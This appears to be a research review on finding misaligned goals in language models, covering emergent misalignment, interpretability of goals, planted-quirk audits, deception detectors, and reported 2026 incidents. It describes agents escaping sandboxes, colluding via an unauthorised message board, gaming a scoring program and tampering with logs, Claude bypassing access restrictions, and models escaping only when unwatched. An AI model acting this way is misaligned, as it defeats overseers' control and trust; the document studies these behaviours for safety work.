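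This would explain Betley and colleagues' control experiment. It would also explain *inoculation prompting*, in which developers change the prompts in the training data to request the bad behaviour, so that learning it doesn't make the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also cite less sinister cases. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Another model learned from written descriptions alone that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, and replied in German when told to be Pangolin.

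Concepts of villains, satirists and careless advisers would be enough for this explanation, provided that the model also represents how such characters' behaviour in one situation relates to their behaviour in others. The model wouldn't need a concept of misalignment as such. It got these concepts from human writing, so people have them too. If the explanation holds, misaligned behaviour should therefore have causes that people recognise, such as resentment or ambition, and text about these characters should help researchers find the relevant features. The explanation also gives developers a reason to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which models pretrained on more descriptions of malign AI behaved worse after post-training.

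### Objections to the account

Li and colleagues object that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil character. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and compared them with the original models instructed to be evil. In all four fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.86. In the instructed models, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. So fine-tuning did not make the models adopt one evil character for every question. Marks and colleagues could reply that the probability of each character depends on the question, but unless they can say how, their account predicts less than it seemed to.

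*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. To test which explanation is right, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in each role as the original model did. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show that a change of character can happen without this damage.

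Others doubt that the effect is robust enough to support any of these explanations. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They did reproduce the original misalignment, so their result is mainly a reason not to read much into quick realignment, such as Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that 120 examples of secure code almost completely realigned GPT-4o.

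Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence may be skewed, because features that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than features it creates, and researchers would then mostly find the reused ones. Some new features do exist, though one study found that under 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. Many such features concern refusals or the format of a conversation.

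### Goals formed by long reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment results from brief fine-tuning, which leaves a model much as it was before. Long reinforcement learning could be different. Marks and colleagues point out that no character from human writing directs the play of a self-taught network such as AlphaZero.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might still rely on characters. Post-training may add little that is new, though researchers dispute this for reinforcement learning. Training also tends to reuse what is already there, and a model that can imitate goal-directed people can pursue goals by doing so. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. The second might not hold if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. A commenter on *the persona selection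 model* at the forum LessWrong raises the possibility that reinforcement learning on a large enough scale would distort the existing character instead of switching to another. Marks and colleagues have the impression that their account did not become noticeably less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

Post-training already affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the result that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across many versions, the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%. The preference might belong to the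 model as a whole, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to other characters it writes.

A model could also deceive people without portraying a deceiver. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Training rewards the model for answering well but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know about them, so he isn't lying, and a feature for dishonest characters might never become active.

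Reinforcement learning has already produced misbehaviour unlike that of a stereotypical villain. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often than before the training. The toxic persona feature had also become more active, so in this case a concept from human writing was still a partial warning sign. Nobody has tested whether it would be one for a goal that a model acquired over much longer training.

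## Whether investigators can find and describe a model's goals

A model can have the concept of theft without having a goal of stealing anything. Probes, autoencoders and steering can show which concepts a model has and how those concepts affect its behavior, but anyone deciding whether the model is safe also needs to know its goals.

### What it takes to have a goal

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls the search for a model's concepts *conceptual interpretability*. He argues that safety also requires *propositional interpretability*, which means working out a model's beliefs, goals and similar states. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, a claim that can be true or false.

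Investigators can't identify a model's goals just by knowing which concepts are active in it. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. A model might represent that banks often refuse loans to members of some group because it believes this, wants it to happen, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

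Many people doubt that AI systems have minds, and so doubt that they believe or want anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining a broader class of attitudes that doesn't require a mind. Under his definition, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

An attitude can also be inactive. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and inactive ones in the weights. So an investigator who records a model's activations during a thousand ordinary conversations could miss a goal that becomes active only in unusual circumstances.

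### Two goals behind the same behaviour

Chalmers states a rough principle that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. An investigator therefore needs to know a system's beliefs to infer its goals from its actions.

For example, suppose a model runs in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and could break out. For Model A, escaping has a value of −1 whether or not anyone is watching. For Model B, escaping has a value of 2, but being caught subtracts 10. If p is B's credence (subjective probability) that someone is watching, the expected value of escaping is 2 − 10p, so B escapes when p is below 0.2.

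| Credence that someone is watching | Value of escaping for A | Value of escaping for B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | −7 | Both stay |
| 0.3 | −1 | −1 | Both stay |
| 0.1 | −1 | 1 | A stays, B escapes |

Investigators cannot tell A from B with any number of tests if B assigns each test at least a 20% chance of being watched. An investigator who could read these probabilities would at least know which tests were informative.

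Philosophers have worked on a similar problem about people. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about the brain. He admitted that nobody could do this in practice, because nobody has all those facts. Chalmers points out that investigators of AI are in a much better position, since they can know nearly everything about a network's computation.

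### Whether there is a goal to find

Investigators could know every weight and activation and still be unable to identify a model's goals if those facts don't determine the goals. Chalmers says that theories that identify a state's content by how the system uses it "often leave many indeterminacies". If nothing inside model B corresponded to being watched, and it never encountered a situation in which A and B would act differently, there might be no fact about whether it was A or B.

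The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland go further and regard belief and desire as crude terms from everyday psychology that science may have to replace. Their view seems more plausible for a language model than for a person, because people invented these terms to describe creatures unlike a model. It is also unclear whether a language model's beliefs and desires would be mainly about words, which it is initially trained to predict, or about the world those words describe.

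Models also behave inconsistently. When a model's answer to a factual question depends on the wording, Chalmers takes this as a sign that the model makes different judgements at different times. Its goals could vary in the same way. The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code became much more harmful on prompts resembling the training data than on other prompts, which would be surprising if they pursued a single aim everywhere. According to the persona selection model, some goals belong to the character that a model is portraying, so those goals could change when it portrays a different character.

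Chalmers accepts that psychologists' principles may not apply to AI and that researchers may need to invent better categories than belief and desire. But he thinks some notion of a goal will survive, because researchers who describe only the computation can predict an action without explaining why the system performed it, and can miss patterns that hold across many actions. This argument is strongest for a goal that predicts what a model will do in new situations. A model without such a goal could still do serious harm in some contexts, and an investigator would have to describe its dispositions context by context.

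### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a long-term target called thought logging, in which a system uses the computational facts about a model to list the model's important attitudes as they change. In his example of a chess program, the log would record the goal of winning, the judgement (with credence 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others, so a reader could see that the program has the goal of making the queen move only because it has the goal of winning.

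Some entries might be impossible to write in any existing language. Chalmers suggests that investigators would then need new notation to express those propositions, even if imperfectly. Hewitt and colleagues take a modest step in this direction by proposing to coin words for machine concepts.

Existing methods do better with beliefs than with goals. In causal tracing, for example, researchers give a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupt the activations for the tower's name, so the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which bring the answer back. After researchers edited the layer they had found this way, one model placed the tower in Rome and advised flying there to see it. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not given the model a belief that worked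 in both directions.

Probes can read whole propositions from networks trained on small, artificial worlds. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which colour of disc was on each square. When they changed the activations so that a probe read a white disc instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white disc on that square, so the network was using the representation they changed.

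A more recent method can identify how concepts are combined. Suppose a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru. One probe detects the names and another detects the countries, but these two lists don't show who lives where. A third probe uses a shared pattern in the activations to match each name to its country, so researchers can read the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The method still covers only the kinds of name and relation that its designers chose.

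Chalmers doesn't see how to extend probes to goals. Training a probe requires the right answers, which researchers can get in Othello by looking at the board. To train a probe for goals, they would need independent information about the model's goals, which is what they are trying to find out.

Sparse autoencoders produce features, and a feature need not be a concept, let alone a goal. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. The model might have the explicit goal of flattering people, or it might flatter habitually, as a person can without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. Finding the feature doesn't show which is true.

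The text that a model writes while it reasons seems more promising, because it already consists of sentences and may state goals outright. But earlier experiments showed that models often give false reasons for their answers, and their written reasoning is likely to leave out important attitudes. Developers could train a model to report its internal states more accurately, or train a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. Chalmers calls the first method "just the thought-logging problem all over again". Both methods need correct descriptions to train on, so in both cases the model can learn to give the answers its trainers expect, like the reporter in the vault example.

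### Tests with a planted behaviour

Researchers can give a model a hidden behaviour, so that the correct answer is known, and then check whether auditors find it. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing techniques on such models and calls the hidden behaviours "quirks".

The test is too easy if the model reveals its quirk when asked. One of the benchmark's prompts therefore tells a language model to rewrite answers so that they don't even hint at the quirk. If the original answer is mostly about the quirk, the rewriter must replace it with general helpful content, and the result should look like an ordinary assistant's answer. The prompt also requires the new answer to begin with a given piece of text, because an auditor can write the first words of a confession and let the model continue. A model trained on such rewritten answers could learn to continue without revealing the quirk.

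These precautions make the test more like an investigation of a model that conceals its aims. But a planted quirk, unlike real misalignment, still has to be something people can already put into words, because researchers must describe it well enough to create training data and to recognise a correct answer from an auditor.

The difference limits what a success rate can show. Let q be the share of real hidden goals that people could name, a the auditors' success rate on those goals, and b their success rate on the rest. Then

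overall success rate = qa + (1 − q)b.

A benchmark of planted quirks can estimate only how often auditors find goals they have a concept for. If auditors find 90% of those goals but can never find the others, they find 81% of all goals when they have concepts for 90% of them, and 45% when they have concepts for half. Nobody has measured what share of goals auditors have concepts for. Planted quirks may also be easier to find than goals that form slowly during long reinforcement learning, if training creates the quirks quickly and leaves them separate from the model's other behaviour.

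A failed audit is easier to interpret than a successful one. If auditors know that a model has an easily described quirk and still can't find it, they have little reason to trust the same methods to find something stranger.

### Detectors of deception

Investigators already have a concept of deception, so they would not have to discover a new one to build a detector for it. They could train a probe to separate honest answers from deceptive ones, then use it to flag any new answer it classifies as deceptive, even if the answer looks fine.

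In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't have them. They support this with conceptual arguments, an analysis of earlier experiments and their own case studies. They also consider several workarounds, which they judge useful but not sufficient alone.

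The difficulty comes partly from the definition of deception. A false answer counts as strategic deception only if the model represents the truth and gives the answer to mislead someone. Suppose a model states that a program has no bugs when it has one. The model might have missed the bug, or it might be playing a careless programmer in a story. It might also know about the bug and want the user to run the program anyway. The wording could be identical in all three cases, but only the last is deceptive. To label the answer correctly, researchers would need to know the model's beliefs and goals, which would require the kind of interpretation that the detector was supposed to make easier.

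Researchers could avoid the uncertainty by instructing a model to lie, but a probe could then separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones by detecting the instruction. If every deceptive example in the training and test data follows an instruction to lie, and no honest example does, a probe that detects only the instruction would score 100%. It would still miss every lie the model told without being instructed to.

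Even with perfect labels, most of a detector's flags could be wrong if deception is rare. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag about 100 honest ones and on average 0.95 deceptive ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 will be correct. Reducing false alarms would help, but proving the reduction takes many reliable examples. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test the detector on about 3,000 answers they knew to be honest and get no false alarms.

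A deception detector would also have a limited scope. It would not flag Marks and colleagues' example of the 2024 Olympics, because no character lies, but the user would still get a false impression of what the model knows.

### The motive for an attack

Investigators had to infer a real motive after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board.

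Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

The sequence of events supports the view that the agents wanted a high score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Wanting a high score explains both the early cheating and the later work, while their effort on the scoring program would be hard to explain if they had wanted only to obtain solutions.

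In this case, investigators already had the concepts they needed, because people cheat on tests too, and examiners know what it looks like when someone studies the marking scheme instead of the subject. The agents also left a large written record, though such a record isn't automatically reliable. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

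The finding also doesn't show what the agents ultimately wanted. They may have wanted to understand the scoring program only to score well, and wanted a high score either for its own sake or because training had taught them to finish any task they were given. An agent that cares about scores should lose interest when nothing is scored, whereas one that cares about finishing tasks could break similar rules in ordinary work.

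METR later said, according to The Decoder, that investigators conducting a fuller inquiry into such an incident should trace how the agent's reasoning changed over time, ask whether it would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances, and look for specific reinforcement learning runs that rewarded the behaviour. Evidence about training would help distinguish the two explanations above, because rewarding high scores and rewarding completed work can favour different goals. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

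### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller incidents that raise the same question. Anthropic's model Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. "Unintended" means unintended by Anthropic, not by the model. The actions are consistent with a goal of finishing the task and too little weight on restrictions, but also with a mistake about which restrictions apply. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

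Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing those earlier incidents as the reason. Evidence about what models had done therefore outweighed any reassurance from the company's other methods.

The newest results look better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic reported in November. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping.

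| Model | Scenarios in which the model used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. The improvement could therefore mean that Mythos 5.2 is more like model A, which dislikes escaping, or more like model B, which dislikes getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the model's behavior in real settings harder to predict.

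For the second explanation to account for the whole improvement, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios. This rough estimate assumes that Mythos 5.2 is as willing to escape as Mythos 5 but never does so when it suspects a test, and that Mythos 5 never suspected one. Mythos 5.2 would then escape in 39% of the remaining 8% of scenarios, which is about 3.1% of the total. If Mythos 5 sometimes held back for the same reason, the 92% figure would be higher. A much lower rate of suspicion could still explain part of the improvement, and a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

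Interpretability could help here by showing whether a model represents a situation as a test even when its output doesn't mention one. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic uses interpretability research as evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and testing by outside organisations. Anthropic again rated the risk as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agrees with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But he says the company's judgements about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold are "ultimately" a "function of vibes", because no stated rule connects the data to the verdict.

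Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a structured argument about undetected misalignment. It concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. The report treats context-specific misalignment separately, so its argument doesn't assume that a model has the same goals in every context.

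Four kinds of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they don't share a weakness. To use invented numbers, suppose investigators start with a 20% probability of misalignment, and each kind of evidence makes misalignment three times less likely relative to alignment. Together they lower the probability to about 0.3%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the investigators lack a concept they need, and that in this case all four checks would show no sign of misalignment whether or not the model was misaligned. The probability then falls only to about 1.5%, five times as high, and further checks with the same weakness could never lower it below about 1.2%. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that some misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects.

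OpenAI made a similar concession a week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also revised a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for when a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Such writing is direct evidence about a goal, but a model that considers its grade without writing about it would not leave this evidence.

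In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also monitors every external use in which Astra operates tools. Monitoring flags only the misaligned behaviour it detects, so fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that more of its misbehaviour goes undetected.

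### Three reasons an investigation can fail

Investigators can find nothing even though a model has a hidden goal, and the remedy depends on the reason. They may have no concept that fits the goal. This could happen with a plan like AlphaZero's strangest ones, in a domain where no expert could follow it. One warning sign would be activations that predict a model's actions much better than any description people can give. For example, Zhang and colleagues' random directions predicted part of where misalignment would appear without corresponding to any named concept. A mixture of familiar concepts could have the same effect, so such a sign wouldn't prove that a concept is missing, but it would give investigators somewhere to look. Teaching the concept by example or coining a word for it might help.

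Perhaps more often, investigators have the right concept but don't use it in the right place. For example, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active in a version of GPT-4o that still passed the misalignment test. Investigators could notice this change by measuring that feature, without needing a new concept. Probes are especially prone to this kind of failure, so the remedy is to search more widely, with methods that don't require investigators to choose the concepts in advance.

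Investigators may also have the right concept and apply it, yet be unable to check the answer. Deception is the clearest case. The idea that Mythos 5.2 might avoid escaping only because it suspects a test is easy to understand, and investigators can look for signs of it. But they have no confirmed examples on which to test a detector, and a better vocabulary would not supply any. Investigators who think a language model has a particular goal can check this only against the model's future behaviour, and may see the decisive behaviour too late.
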